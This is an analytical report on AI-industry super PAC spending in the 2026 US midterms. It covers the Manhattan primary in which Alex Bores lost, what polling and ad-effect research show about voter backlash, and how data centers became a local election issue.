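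Leading the Future spent just over $8.1 million against Bores, so the first row implies that the Public First network spent about $13.2 million for him. That matches the $13 million reported in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. The second row implies about $15 million, and the difference of nearly $2 million probably came from smaller groups such as Dream NYC, another super PAC that supported him. "Linked to Anthropic" describes all this money only loosely, since the company barred the use of its own gifts in elections.

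Another $3.3 million from Larsen, the cryptocurrency investor, brings the total for Bores to about $18 million. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) gives the same figure, and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million. The last $2 million or so in the largest total has no obvious source. Bores said after his defeat that "AI oligarchs" had spent over $10 million against him, which is closer to what Leading the Future promised than to what it reported spending.

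Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network, told NOTUS that his side would have half as much money as Leading the Future but far more public support. In Manhattan, however, Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much as the AI group attacking him, and he still lost.

However, a super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million supporting Bores's main rival, Lasher, who used to work for Bloomberg. Together with Leading the Future's $8.1 million, that made about $18 million spent against Bores or for Lasher, almost exactly what outside groups spent supporting Bores.

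### What did the polls and the votes show?

The candidates and the super PACs paid for much of the polling, and their results conflicted. In late February and the first days of March, a poll from the Public First network put Bores at 20 percent, while one from Leading the Future put him at 11 percent, as Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported. A third poll from the same period, for George Conway, a prominent critic of Trump who was also running, put Bores at 11 percent too.

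| Dates | Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 February | For Leading the Future | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| 25 February–2 March | GQR, for Conway | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% |
| 26–27 February | For the Public First network | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| 9–13 March | Hart Research | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% |
| 16–22 April | Honan Strategy Group | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% |
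| 6–9 May | Hart Research | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| 12–14 May | GQR | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% |
| 23 June | Result | 35% | 39% | 11% | 6% |

Leading the Future's pollster surveyed 300 likely voters, and the Public First network's pollster surveyed 608. Their results differed by 9 points, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points with samples of that size. The pollsters probably asked different questions or reached different kinds of voters, and each network had a reason to publish the number it did.

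By mid-May most polls showed Bores and Lasher close, with Schlossberg falling behind. Emerson College, the only nonpartisan pollster in the table, had Lasher ahead by 2 points, well within its margin of error. Almost a third of voters in its poll were undecided. On 23 June Lasher won 41,940 votes and Bores 37,637, a difference of 4,303 out of nearly 108,000.

### Did the attacks beat Bores?

NOTUS called Bores's loss one of the first victories in a competitive election for Leading the Future, which had opposed him. If about 2,150 of Lasher's voters, or one in 50 of all voters in the race, had switched to Bores, the two would have tied. A six-month, $8 million attack campaign could plausibly have lost him that many votes.

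But several other things could also have made the difference, and in a race this close, anything that moved a few thousand votes can look decisive. Nadler endorsed Lasher on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*, and Governor Kathy Hochul supported him too. Bloomberg's $10 million was more than Leading the Future spent. Lasher also did well on the Upper East Side, where many people had expected Bores to win.

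Leading the Future had the most to gain from claiming credit for the loss, because its warning to other politicians works better if they think the attacks succeeded. Yet when Axios asked about the loss, Vlasto talked instead about the group's plans to support candidates who wanted national AI rules. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, took this as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible. Calvin was reading a lot into one statement, since the group may have preferred not to boast about its spending to a public that disliked it.

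### Did the attacks nearly elect him?

Calvin thought the attacks had backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Bores's campaign had welcomed the attention from the start, and NPR's reporters also thought the advertising had mainly raised his profile. Encode AI has an interest in this account because it wants other legislators to believe that taking on the industry is safe.

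The timing does not fit a backlash against the attack ads very well. In early February, about two months after the first attack ad, a poll by the firm that worked for Leading the Future still had Bores at 9 percent. His support grew later, when the Public First network and others were spending heavily to promote him, so any backlash is hard to separate from the effect of the ads in his favor.

Lasher's support also grew, even though neither AI network spent money on him. Between Hart Research's March and May polls, he gained 6 points and Bores gained 2. Both gains are small enough to be chance, but they do not suggest that voters were rallying to Bores in particular. Many former Schlossberg supporters and undecided voters may just have moved toward the two candidates with legislative experience.

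The backlash among donors is easier to see. Larsen said he joined in because OpenAI had threatened to punish candidates who wanted sensible rules, according to Newsday (2026). The Public First network exists to counter Leading the Future. The attacks probably helped Bores a great deal by attracting about $18 million in support, whether or not many voters sympathized with him as a target.

### Did the AI money decide very little?

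Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that neither side gained much, because Leading the Future still got a representative who supports AI regulation and the Public First network missed its chance to say it had elected a champion of the cause. Kovacevich's group represents the industry through ordinary lobbying, so he may have an interest in making super PACs look like a poor investment.

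Carson said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too," adding, "We win either way." On AI policy, Carson seems to be right. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers, which could cost AI companies far more than publishing safety frameworks. On election night, Lasher told the two AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues from either of them.

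If Carson meant that, $13 million was a lot to pay for the difference between the two men. The spending is easier to justify as a promise to other politicians. Kovacevich read both networks' spending this way, with Leading the Future warning legislators that it would attack them if they pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, and the Public First network promising to defend them.

The Manhattan result could either encourage or deter a state legislator thinking of sponsoring the next RAISE Act. Bores lost, but he rose from relative obscurity to second place in a race that drew national attention. However, he had help from very rich allies, and Kovacevich thought another battle like this one was unlikely. A sponsor who could not count on the same help might still fear $8 million in attack ads.

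### How did the other candidates do?

CNBC counted the results in early July. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries, two had not yet had theirs, and only Jackson had lost. The Public First network had backed candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won. Both records are less impressive than they sound because many of the winners, including a large number of incumbents, were favorites from the start.

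The spending was much more concentrated than the list of races suggests. Leading the Future had spent about $24 million by the end of June, a third of it against Bores. The Public First network had spent about $20 million, roughly two-thirds of it supporting Bores, the only candidate it backed who lost.

Doug Fiefia won his Republican primary for the Utah state Senate on the same day Bores lost. Fiefia had resisted White House pressure over his AI transparency bill, and he criticized AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money during his campaign. His win suggests that a Republican can support AI regulation in a conservative state without losing his party's voters. But he faced nothing like the advertising campaign against Bores, so his win is weaker evidence about whether such a candidate can survive that kind of campaign.

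*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs in the spring and summer, of which $30.8 million went to the winning side. Their worst defeat was in Illinois, where they spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic nomination for the Senate. They also spent $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in a Democratic House primary there. Stratton and Ford both won. White thought it was unclear at the time whether voters were reacting against the industry's money or the groups had just picked strong opponents.

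White also assessed the cryptocurrency and AI groups together in 88 seats where they spent money in the primaries. They got the result they wanted in 80 (91 percent), but only 72 percent of their money went to the winning side.

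## Does support from an AI super PAC cost a candidate votes?

The AI and cryptocurrency groups got the result they wanted in most of the primaries they entered, so their support did not cause most of the candidates they backed to lose. It may still have lost them votes, since a backlash that takes a few points from a favorite who wins by 30 could go unnoticed.

Politico wrote in May that a backlash could come "if Americans grow fed up with the heavy spending." Some politicians were more certain, including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, who said of the AI industry that "their money will end up being toxic anyway" (Good Morning America, 2026).

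For an AI group's support to cost a candidate votes on balance, four things have to be true:

1. Voters distrust the AI industry.
2. They find out that the industry is supporting a particular candidate.
3. Some of that candidate's supporters vote for someone else, or stay at home, because of it.
4. Those lost votes outnumber the votes that the industry's advertising wins.

### Distrust of AI and distrust of political money

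The surveys leave little doubt that Americans are wary of AI. This wariness probably goes along with distrust of the industry, but a person can want slower progress without having a strong opinion of the companies. The surveys had many more questions about AI than about the companies that sell it.

Dislike of political money is at least as widespread. In the Politico poll, 41 percent said special interest groups had too much influence over politics, 23 percent said they had the right amount and 12 percent said they had too little. More people objected when asked about money. Politico's *Republicans and Democrats agree on 1 big election issue* describes a companion survey by the same polling firm, in which 72 percent agreed that there was too much money in American politics and 5 percent disagreed. Fifty-three percent, and 56 percent of Trump voters, saw special-interest money as a kind of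 corruption that needs stricter regulation rather than as free speech that deserves protection.

Six in ten also said billionaires had too much influence, including 75 percent of Harris voters and 55 percent of Trump voters. Nonvoters were more likely to answer "I don't know," so voters were more critical than these totals suggest.

It's hard to act on this feeling when voting, though. If both candidates have rich supporters, believing that all such money is corrupt gives a voter no reason to prefer either one. In the Manhattan primary, for example, AI money supported Alex Bores and Michael Bloomberg's money supported Micah Lasher. Each of the last three midterms also set a spending record, so expensive campaigns are still worth the money to their funders even though Americans dislike them.

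### What did Politico's match-ups measure?

The Politico poll came closest to testing whether a group's support matters. It presented hypothetical contests between candidates backed by different campaign groups. Respondents were "much less likely" to choose a candidate whose group wanted looser AI regulation than one whose group wanted stricter rules for AI and technology companies. They also leaned toward candidates backed by a group that wanted to protect the environment and prevent climate change. Politico's article gave no percentages for these results, so "much less likely" could mean a gap of 10 points or 40.

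Even a gap of 40 points would be weak evidence that AI money in itself loses a candidate votes. All the candidates in these contests had support from campaign groups, so a general dislike of outside money would hurt them all and mostly cancel out. The groups differed in the policies they wanted. Two-thirds of the same respondents favored some kind of AI regulation, so it isn't surprising that they preferred the candidate whose supporters agreed with them. The environmental result also suggests that people were judging the groups by their causes.

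A poll that separated the money from the policy would have to hold the policy fixed. Suppose that 40 percent of respondents choose a candidate who wants light AI rules when the question mentions no campaign group, and that 35 percent choose the same candidate when it adds that AI investors are paying for advertisements. The 5-point drop is the cost of the money. If a candidate who wants strict rules gets 60 percent, the other 20 points are the cost of the position, and the candidate would pay that cost without ever receiving any help. (All three percentages are invented.)

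Other surveys have the same problem. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, found in a January 2026 survey that Americans were willing to vote against candidates over their positions on AI. The institute had publicly warned against preemption, but it says it worded its questions as neutrally as it could. The finding is about candidates' positions, and a candidate can favor light rules without support from Leading the Future.

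The wording of the match-ups also favored the Public First network. "A group advocating for stricter rules" is how the network would describe itself, while an opponent would more likely mention Anthropic, as Jack Schlossberg did in Manhattan. Some voters who like that description might like the group less after hearing that its largest known donor was an AI company. So the match-ups may exaggerate both how much this network's support helps a candidate and how much Leading the Future's support hurts one.

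### Do voters know who is paying?

In April, hardly anyone knew that these groups existed.

| Group | Share of adults who had heard of it |
|---|---|
| National Rifle Association | 48% |
| Planned Parenthood Action Fund | 36% |
| Leading the Future | 9% |
| Fairshake | 3% |

In a sample of 2,035, that is about 183 people for Leading the Future and 61 for Fairshake. Some of those 61 were probably mistaken. In experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*), 2 to 4 percent of participants who watched only a car insurance commercial still said they had seen a campaign ad. Careless answers alone could therefore produce a figure close to Fairshake's 3 percent.

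People were also wrong about which industries were spending the most. In Politico's poll, 29 percent chose oil and natural gas, making it the most common answer, ahead of AI and technology groups and cryptocurrency groups.

These figures are a limited guide to later months. The polling firm asked before the most expensive weeks of the Manhattan race, and recognition was probably higher in the places where the groups advertised. Voters can also dislike "AI billionaires" without knowing the name Leading the Future. On the other hand, knowing that the group supports a candidate on your ballot requires much more than having heard of it.

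The ads seldom help voters make the connection. Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns by the two AI networks and found that they often did not mention AI. Examples include the Public First network's ads for Carlos De La Cruz and Colin Allred in Texas and Leading the Future's ad for Chris Gober. By August, critics of the technology industry had collected over 175 of the AI groups' ads for federal and state candidates, and most of those did not discuss AI either, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Sponsor names such as "American Mission" and "Jobs and Democracy PAC" also don't sound like technology companies.

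All this supports Jim Renacci's remark to Politico that many people don't judge political money until they learn where it comes from. He was talking about cryptocurrency, but in the spring the same was true of AI money.

### Would people who found out change their vote?

The advocacy group Guardrails Action surveyed over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, which have close Senate races. Three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate if they learned the candidate had taken a donation from an AI super PAC (Landymore, 2026, *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*). A quarter said they would switch parties to vote for someone who took a strong stance against AI companies and data center construction. Charles Blaettler, political director of the related super PAC Guardrails Alliance, said AI super PACs were "more toxic with voters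 than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC," the pro-Israel lobbying group.

Guardrails campaigns against AI money, so it had a reason to word the question in the way most likely to get this answer. The question also refers to a candidate who "accepted a donation", but super PACs are not allowed to donate to candidates. That wording makes the candidate sound responsible for the support, when a super PAC can advertise for someone who never asked for its help. Voters may be more forgiving of a candidate who can truthfully say they didn't ask.

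A deeper problem is that asking people whether something would make them less likely to vote for a candidate doesn't measure how many votes the candidate would lose. The three-quarters must include many people who would never have voted for that candidate anyway, since no real candidate has the support of everyone in the sample. It also includes people who would still vote for their party but can register disapproval by saying "less likely".

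The claim that a quarter of voters would switch parties is especially hard to believe. In a famous case of split-ticket voting in 2024, Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate race by a margin more than 7 points smaller than Kamala Harris's in the state. Each voter who switches parties moves the margin by two votes, so a net 4 percent or so of voters choosing both Trump and Brown would be enough to explain the difference. Brown was a well-known senator with a long record in Ohio, and it would be remarkable if a candidate's stance on AI could move six times as many people.

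Still, the survey probably shows which way opinion would move. Learning of an AI super PAC's support is unlikely to make voters like a candidate more, except perhaps some of the Trump voters who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

### How many votes does the advertising win?

A candidate who loses a few votes over a super PAC's support still gains overall if its ads win more. Experiments suggest that the ads usually win few votes.

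Coppock and colleagues tested 49 ads during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, the pollster YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 people, and the researchers randomly assigned them to watch either campaign ads or a car insurance commercial. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they would vote. Because the assignment was random, a consistent difference between the groups has to come from the ads.

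The researchers ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an ad moved opinion of its target by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, in the direction the sponsor wanted. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the true effect on voting intentions could be anything from slightly below zero to about 2 points. A later note, *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, lists eight mistakes in the paper, none of which changes its conclusions.

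The study also compared ads from outside groups with ads from the candidates' own campaigns. The groups' ads moved voting intentions by 2.3 points less, or by 1.6 points less after adjusting for which candidate an ad was about and whether it was an attack. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the two kinds of ad had almost the same effect on the candidates' favorability. This is only indirect evidence about AI money, because the study compared two kinds of sponsor, not viewers who knew a group's donors with viewers who did not.

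Real ads may have less effect than the ones in these experiments, since the participants answered questions right after watching. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) cite a 2018 review by Kalla and Broockman, who found that many kinds of campaign messages had almost no persuasive effect in general elections. The effects of early messages had worn off by election day, and persuasion close to the election "fails reliably."

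But the AI groups did most of their spending in primaries, often for little-known House candidates, and advertising works better on voters who know less about the candidates. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* describes a study of television ads from 2000 to 2018 by Lynn Vavreck, John Sides and a third political scientist. They compared neighboring counties in different television markets, where similar voters saw different numbers of ads. Running 100 more ads than the other side gained a candidate about 0.02 points of the vote in presidential races and 0.08 or 0.09 points in House races. Going from a very large disadvantage in advertising to a very large advantage would gain a House candidate about 0.9 points.

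Those figures are for general elections, in which most voters can choose by party. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so ads probably have a larger effect. And as Vavreck told The New Republic, "small does not mean inconsequential, especially in a close race."

A sponsor that tests its ads can also do better than average. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* analyzes 617 ads that 51 campaigns tested on over 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. It finds small but meaningful differences in how persuasive the ads were, so a group that tests several ads and runs only the best should win a few more votes with the same money. Several of the researchers work for Swayable, which sells this kind of testing. The AI groups could use such tests to find out whether mentioning AI hurts, which may be one reason they so rarely mention it.

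### When would the backlash outweigh the ads?

In a hypothetical two-candidate race, 100,000 people vote, and 10 percent of them learn that an AI super PAC supports one of the candidates. If a tenth of those 10,000 people switch to the opponent, the candidate loses 1,000 votes, or 1 point of vote share. If the super PAC's ads gained the candidate 0.7 points, like the average ad in the 2016 experiments, the result is a net loss of 0.3 points. If the ads gained 3 points, which is optimistic but not absurd for an unknown candidate in a primary, the result is a net gain of 2 points.

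These assumptions are fairly generous to the backlash argument. Ten percent awareness is slightly higher than the share of adults who had heard of Leading the Future. Only people who were going to vote for the candidate can desert. If the candidate started with 40 percent support, about 4,000 of the 10,000 people who found out were supporters. For 1,000 of them to leave, one in four would have to change their vote because of who paid for some advertising.

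The next table shows what share of the people who find out would have to switch in order to cancel the gain from the ads.

| Share of voters who find out | To cancel a gain of 0.7 points | To cancel a gain of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (as many as had heard of Fairshake) | 23% | 100% |
| 9% (as many as had heard of Leading the Future) | 8% | 33% |
| 30% | 2% | 10% |
| 60% | 1% | 5% |

With awareness as low as it was in April, a backlash could outweigh only fairly weak advertising. If most voters knew about the support, even a small amount of disapproval would be enough to outweigh the advertising. The calculation leaves out voters who like the candidate more after learning of the support. It also leaves out those who stay home instead of switching to the opponent, which reduces the candidate's margin by half as much.

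### Can opponents make the spending an issue?

Senator Chris Murphy advised his party to make more voters aware of AI super PAC spending. "Democrats' best approach is to make their spending an issue," he told Politico. He and Renacci partly agree, since both expected voters to mind the spending once they knew about it.

Telling voters about an opponent's AI money through ads is expensive, however, and there is no obvious reason to expect these ads to have more than the small effects that researchers find for other political ads. A campaign should run one only if it would win more votes than an ad about, say, the cost of living. News coverage is free, and Bores got a lot of it by talking about Leading the Future's attacks. But he was the industry's target and also had AI money supporting him, so his race can't show what happens when voters learn that an opponent has the industry's support.

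Murphy's advice is also awkward for Democrats in general, because both AI networks have a super PAC that supports Democratic candidates. If the party makes AI money a scandal, it will have to explain why some of its own members benefited from it.

Democrats eventually tried something similar. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that in late October they bought $4 million of ads about AI, aimed at Republican incumbents in four competitive House districts. The ads tested voters' anxiety about AI, a broader message than attacking who paid for the other side's ads.

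After the June primaries, Axios concluded that challenging the AI industry was not proving politically toxic. That doesn't show that the industry's support hurts a candidate, since voters could easily reward a critic of AI companies without checking who paid for the opponent's ads.

The AI groups became more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races, according to Sledge. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." If Leading the Future believed that its support lost candidates votes, it would make sense to spend in safe seats and stay out of close races, where a point or two could defeat an ally.

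But a group that thought its ads worked well might also back candidates in safe seats, because that is a cheap way to gain a grateful member of Congress. White describes Fairshake as spreading fairly small amounts across races its candidates were always going to win, to reward loyalty and improve its record. Fairshake was already advertising a 91 percent success rate after the 2024 elections, when the cryptocurrency industry thought its spending was very effective.

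## Did AI become an issue on which people voted?

Most Americans were wary of AI in 2026, but very few named it as their most important issue. An opinion on AI changes a vote only if the candidates differ on AI and the voter cares more about that than about their other differences. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still vote on the price of groceries, or may find that both candidates promise to rein in AI.

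Data centers came much closer to being a voting issue than AI did.

### How did AI rank among voters' concerns?

Gallup (2026) asks adults every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words. From January to July, no more than 1 percent gave an answer that Gallup filed under "advancement of computers/technology," its closest category to AI. In July, 28 percent named the government or poor leadership and 11 percent the cost of living. Only 1 percent named jobs or unemployment that month, though some of them may have been worried about AI.

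AI did little better when pollsters put it on a list. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4 percent of voters chose AI as their first or second issue, compared with 46 percent for the cost of living. An NBC News poll in October offered AI data centers as an answer, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, and its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option," according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

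| Survey | Question | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, January–July | Most important problem, in people's own words | 1% or less, for computers and technology |
| Echelon Insights, June | Top issue, from a list | 1% (4% as first or second choice) |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3%, for AI data centers |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove people's votes | 1% |

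Cryptocurrency also ranked low in the Politico poll, with 4 percent saying they would weigh a candidate's stance on it. This helps Fairshake, because a legislator who votes for the industry's bill has little to fear from voters and may gain a rich ally. Weigel (2026) observes in *The year tech started losing* that the industry's ads don't try to make voters care more about the issue.

An issue can still hurt a candidate when few voters rank it highly. In Echelon's survey, only 2 percent chose abortion as their first or second issue, fewer than chose AI, yet few campaign managers would tell a candidate to ignore it. A small group can also decide a close race. If 3 percent of voters choose entirely on AI, and two-thirds of them back the candidate who wants stricter rules when they would otherwise have split evenly, that candidate's margin improves by 1 point.

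### Why do the exit polls seem to disagree?

More than half of voters called AI data centers a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Reason reports much the same result from NBC's exit polls. The two networks have shared an exit poll in past elections, so both results probably come from the same poll.

The exit poll result is compatible with Cygnal's 1 percent because the two polls asked very different questions. People can name only one top issue but can call many issues major factors, and they can easily say yes to one the pollster has just mentioned. The exit poll therefore probably overstates how many votes data centers moved, while the most-important-issue questions miss people for whom data centers were the second or third consideration. CBS itself notes that data centers were not voters' most important issue.

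The exit polls that CBS and Reason describe covered data centers, so they can't show how many people voted on AI in general. Cygnal did ask about AI, and its respondents also wanted action. Asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### How did data centers become a local grievance?

Levy (2026) writes in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* that few people had heard of a data center two years before the election. In September 2025, a Heatmap poll still found 44 percent in favor of building them and 42 percent against. By the summer of 2026, only 14 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were willing to live near one, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

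Brookings suggests that unease about AI focused on data centers because they need local permits, so residents can go to a council meeting and try to stop one. Towns have no say in when technology companies release a new model.

In the same Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77 percent of respondents also worried that data centers would raise their electricity costs. A utility that builds power plants and lines for a data center may spread some of the expense across all its customers. In New Mexico, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex, an environmental group challenged the state's approval of wells that would supply the complex with millions of gallons of water. Farmers and ranchers there, already suffering from drought, worried about their water rights. Levy describes conservative ranchers and environmental groups joining forces over water and shrinking farmland.

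Tax breaks added to the resentment. Texas exempts data centers from its sales tax. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites the research group Good Jobs First as saying the cost is nearing a projected $3.3 billion. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed politicians giving away billions while closing schools for lack of money.

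Data centers still had some powerful supporters. Trump said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" one for the jobs and taxes, though he admitted they needed "a little public relations help." Building trades unions, whose members work on the projects, also defended them at town meetings.

### Who advertised about them?

From January to August, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads mentioning data centers in races for governor, the House and the Senate. The figure comes from an NPR analysis of data from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact, published in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). About $32 million of that went to races for governor, which makes sense because states have much more control than Congress over where companies can build data centers.

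Spending was almost equal, with over $22 million supporting Republicans and over $21 million supporting Democrats. But more than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where much of the advertising came from a contest among Republicans. Six of the nine data center ads in the governor's race there attacked Burt Jones, who lost the Republican runoff in June. Democrats ran nearly twice as many different ads as Republicans and spread them over more states.

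By the end of the campaign, Democrats had pulled far ahead, accounting for $234 million of the $311 million spent on advertising in 137 races, compared with $71 million from Republicans. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes a memo in which the advocacy group Climate Power cited these figures, which also come from AdImpact. If the two counts cover similar races, Democrats paid for about four-fifths of the advertising after August.

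The total is roughly three times what the super PACs of both AI networks had raised, but it overstates how much of the campaign was about data centers, because an ad counts in full even if it mentions them only once. One such ad, for the Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, promised to lower costs and make housing affordable before mentioning AI data centers and energy bills.

### What happened in the August primaries?

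Three Democrats who wanted tough limits on data centers won contested primaries in Michigan and Kansas on 4 August (Cama and Crampton, 2026, *Data center foes win big in Tuesday’s primaries*).

William Lawrence is the candidate who most plausibly won on the issue. A co-founder of the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, he ran against better-funded opponents for a competitive House seat around Lansing, Michigan. His first television ad was about data centers, and he called for a federal moratorium on them. His rivals wanted environmental protections and a local say over projects, so voters could choose between different positions.

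Abdul El-Sayed published a data center platform in January, when he was far behind in the polls, and went on to win Michigan's Senate primary. In Kansas, Cindy Holscher won the nomination for governor after dropping her support for data centers and calling for a statewide moratorium. Both also differed from their opponents in other ways. El-Sayed was a progressive running against the more moderate Representative Haley Stevens, and some of his voters would have preferred him regardless of his position on data centers.

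The Republican primary in Kansas, however, suggests that AI was not a deciding issue there. Ty Masterson's opponents attacked him for supporting tax incentives for data centers, and he won easily. Two Democrats who had campaigned for crackdowns, Alex Bores in New York and Liban Mohamed in Utah, lost their primaries in June.

### What did the ballot measures ask?

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or enabled construction. The one loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review requirement for industrial projects, including data centers. Reason reports two losses, but Mills's breakdown accounts for all 41 measures and shows only one.

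Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, describes what many of the measures would do:

- Ohio had 21 of them. Granville, Piqua and several other towns banned data centers outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those using more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average electricity use of 20,000 homes.
- Illinois had seven, including moratoriums and advisory questions on whether to allow new facilities.
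- Voters in one Wisconsin community required a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million.
- In Nevada, voters rejected a proposal to allow data centers in part of the Eldorado Valley.

The results are lopsided, but these places are not a representative sample of the country, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where a company wants to build and residents are already angry about it. Some of the measures were also only advisory, so officials could ignore the result. The number of measures is still striking, since an earlier count in Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* included only five for the whole year.

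Ballot measures also let people oppose data centers without voting against their party. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said that Democratic and Republican areas had voted similarly on these measures. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates for Congress.

### Is opposition to data centers opposition to AI?

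Annenberg's repeat survey is the best evidence that opposition to data centers is different from opposition to AI. Between late winter and summer, opposition to nearby data centers rose by about 12 points while opinions of AI hardly changed. If people had turned against data centers because they were turning against AI, their opinions of AI should have worsened too.

Cost seems to explain much of the difference. In a survey reported in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, opposition rose to almost 60 percent when the question added a hypothetical $50 cost increase. A Republican operative told NPR that the most popular position the party had found was to allow data centers "as long as they pay for their own energy," which suggests that people who hold this position object to the cost of data centers rather than to what the computers are used for.

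People also object to data centers for reasons other than bills. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" and said that "nobody actually works" there. Some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Telling participants that data centers also support Netflix and GPS navigation did little to change their minds. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry less about any particular use of AI than about a world "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. Brookings similarly calls data centers a "proxy" for larger worries about AI and jobs.

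The proxy theory may explain why some people disliked data centers from the start, but it doesn't explain the rise in opposition during 2026 very well. It also offers the Public First network little encouragement, because a town that bans data centers hasn't taken a position on safety audits for AI models or on whether federal law should override state law.

### Which party did voters trust?

Republicans had a small edge on AI in a New York Times/Siena poll in September. In Climate Power's post-election survey, conducted by Hart Research, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground districts. Climate Power said neither party had led on that issue in August.

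These results may not conflict, because they measure opinion on AI and data centers separately, and battleground districts are not the whole country. Democrats had also spent more than $200 million on ads about data centers. Still, Knox (2026) reports in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* that voters preferred Democrats on almost everything that year, which makes a 21-point lead less impressive. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and wants Democrats to believe that data centers are a winning issue.

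Candidates of both parties took tougher positions on data centers, which made it harder for voters to choose between them on the issue. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, promised to end the state's tax break for data centers. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, put new conditions on data centers after his Republican opponent called him too friendly to technology companies. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who had promoted data centers as lieutenant governor, introduced a bill to protect electricity customers from the centers' costs, but told an interviewer that it was "not really a shift."

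Even Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida whom Leading the Future supported, promised in an ad to protect families from data centers that "jack up utility rates." A committee supporting him spent over $2.5 million on the ad.

This convergence may explain why Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to an analysis posted on X and cited by Reason. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the ads no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats may also have used the issue most in districts that were already difficult for them. The simplest explanation is that the ads didn't work. Comparing winners and losers can't show which of these explanations is right.

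Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication had records favoring rapid AI development, and counted this as a defeat for the industry. But it doesn't report how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. If 80 percent of all House Republicans did, 12 of any 15 losers would be expected to have such a record even if AI had not affected anyone's vote.

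## What happened in November, and what does it prove?

The AI super PACs had plenty of money for the general election and spent little of it. In July, Leading the Future had $31 million on hand, and Axios thought the biggest spending might still be ahead. By 26 October, the network had spent $7.4 million on general election races and had $34 million in cash, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. It spent about $10 million on the whole general election campaign, Stan reported, which was less than half of what it had spent by the end of June.

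Most of that $10 million went to safe seats, which fits Sledge's late-October finding that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White reports in *Election results* that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent $512,000 supporting Representative Josh Gottheimer in a New Jersey district that forecasters rated solidly Democratic.

The Public First network also seems to have done less than it planned. Brad Carson, one of its leaders, said in July that it would spend in 50 to 60 races. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, counted nearly 50 races for the two networks combined.

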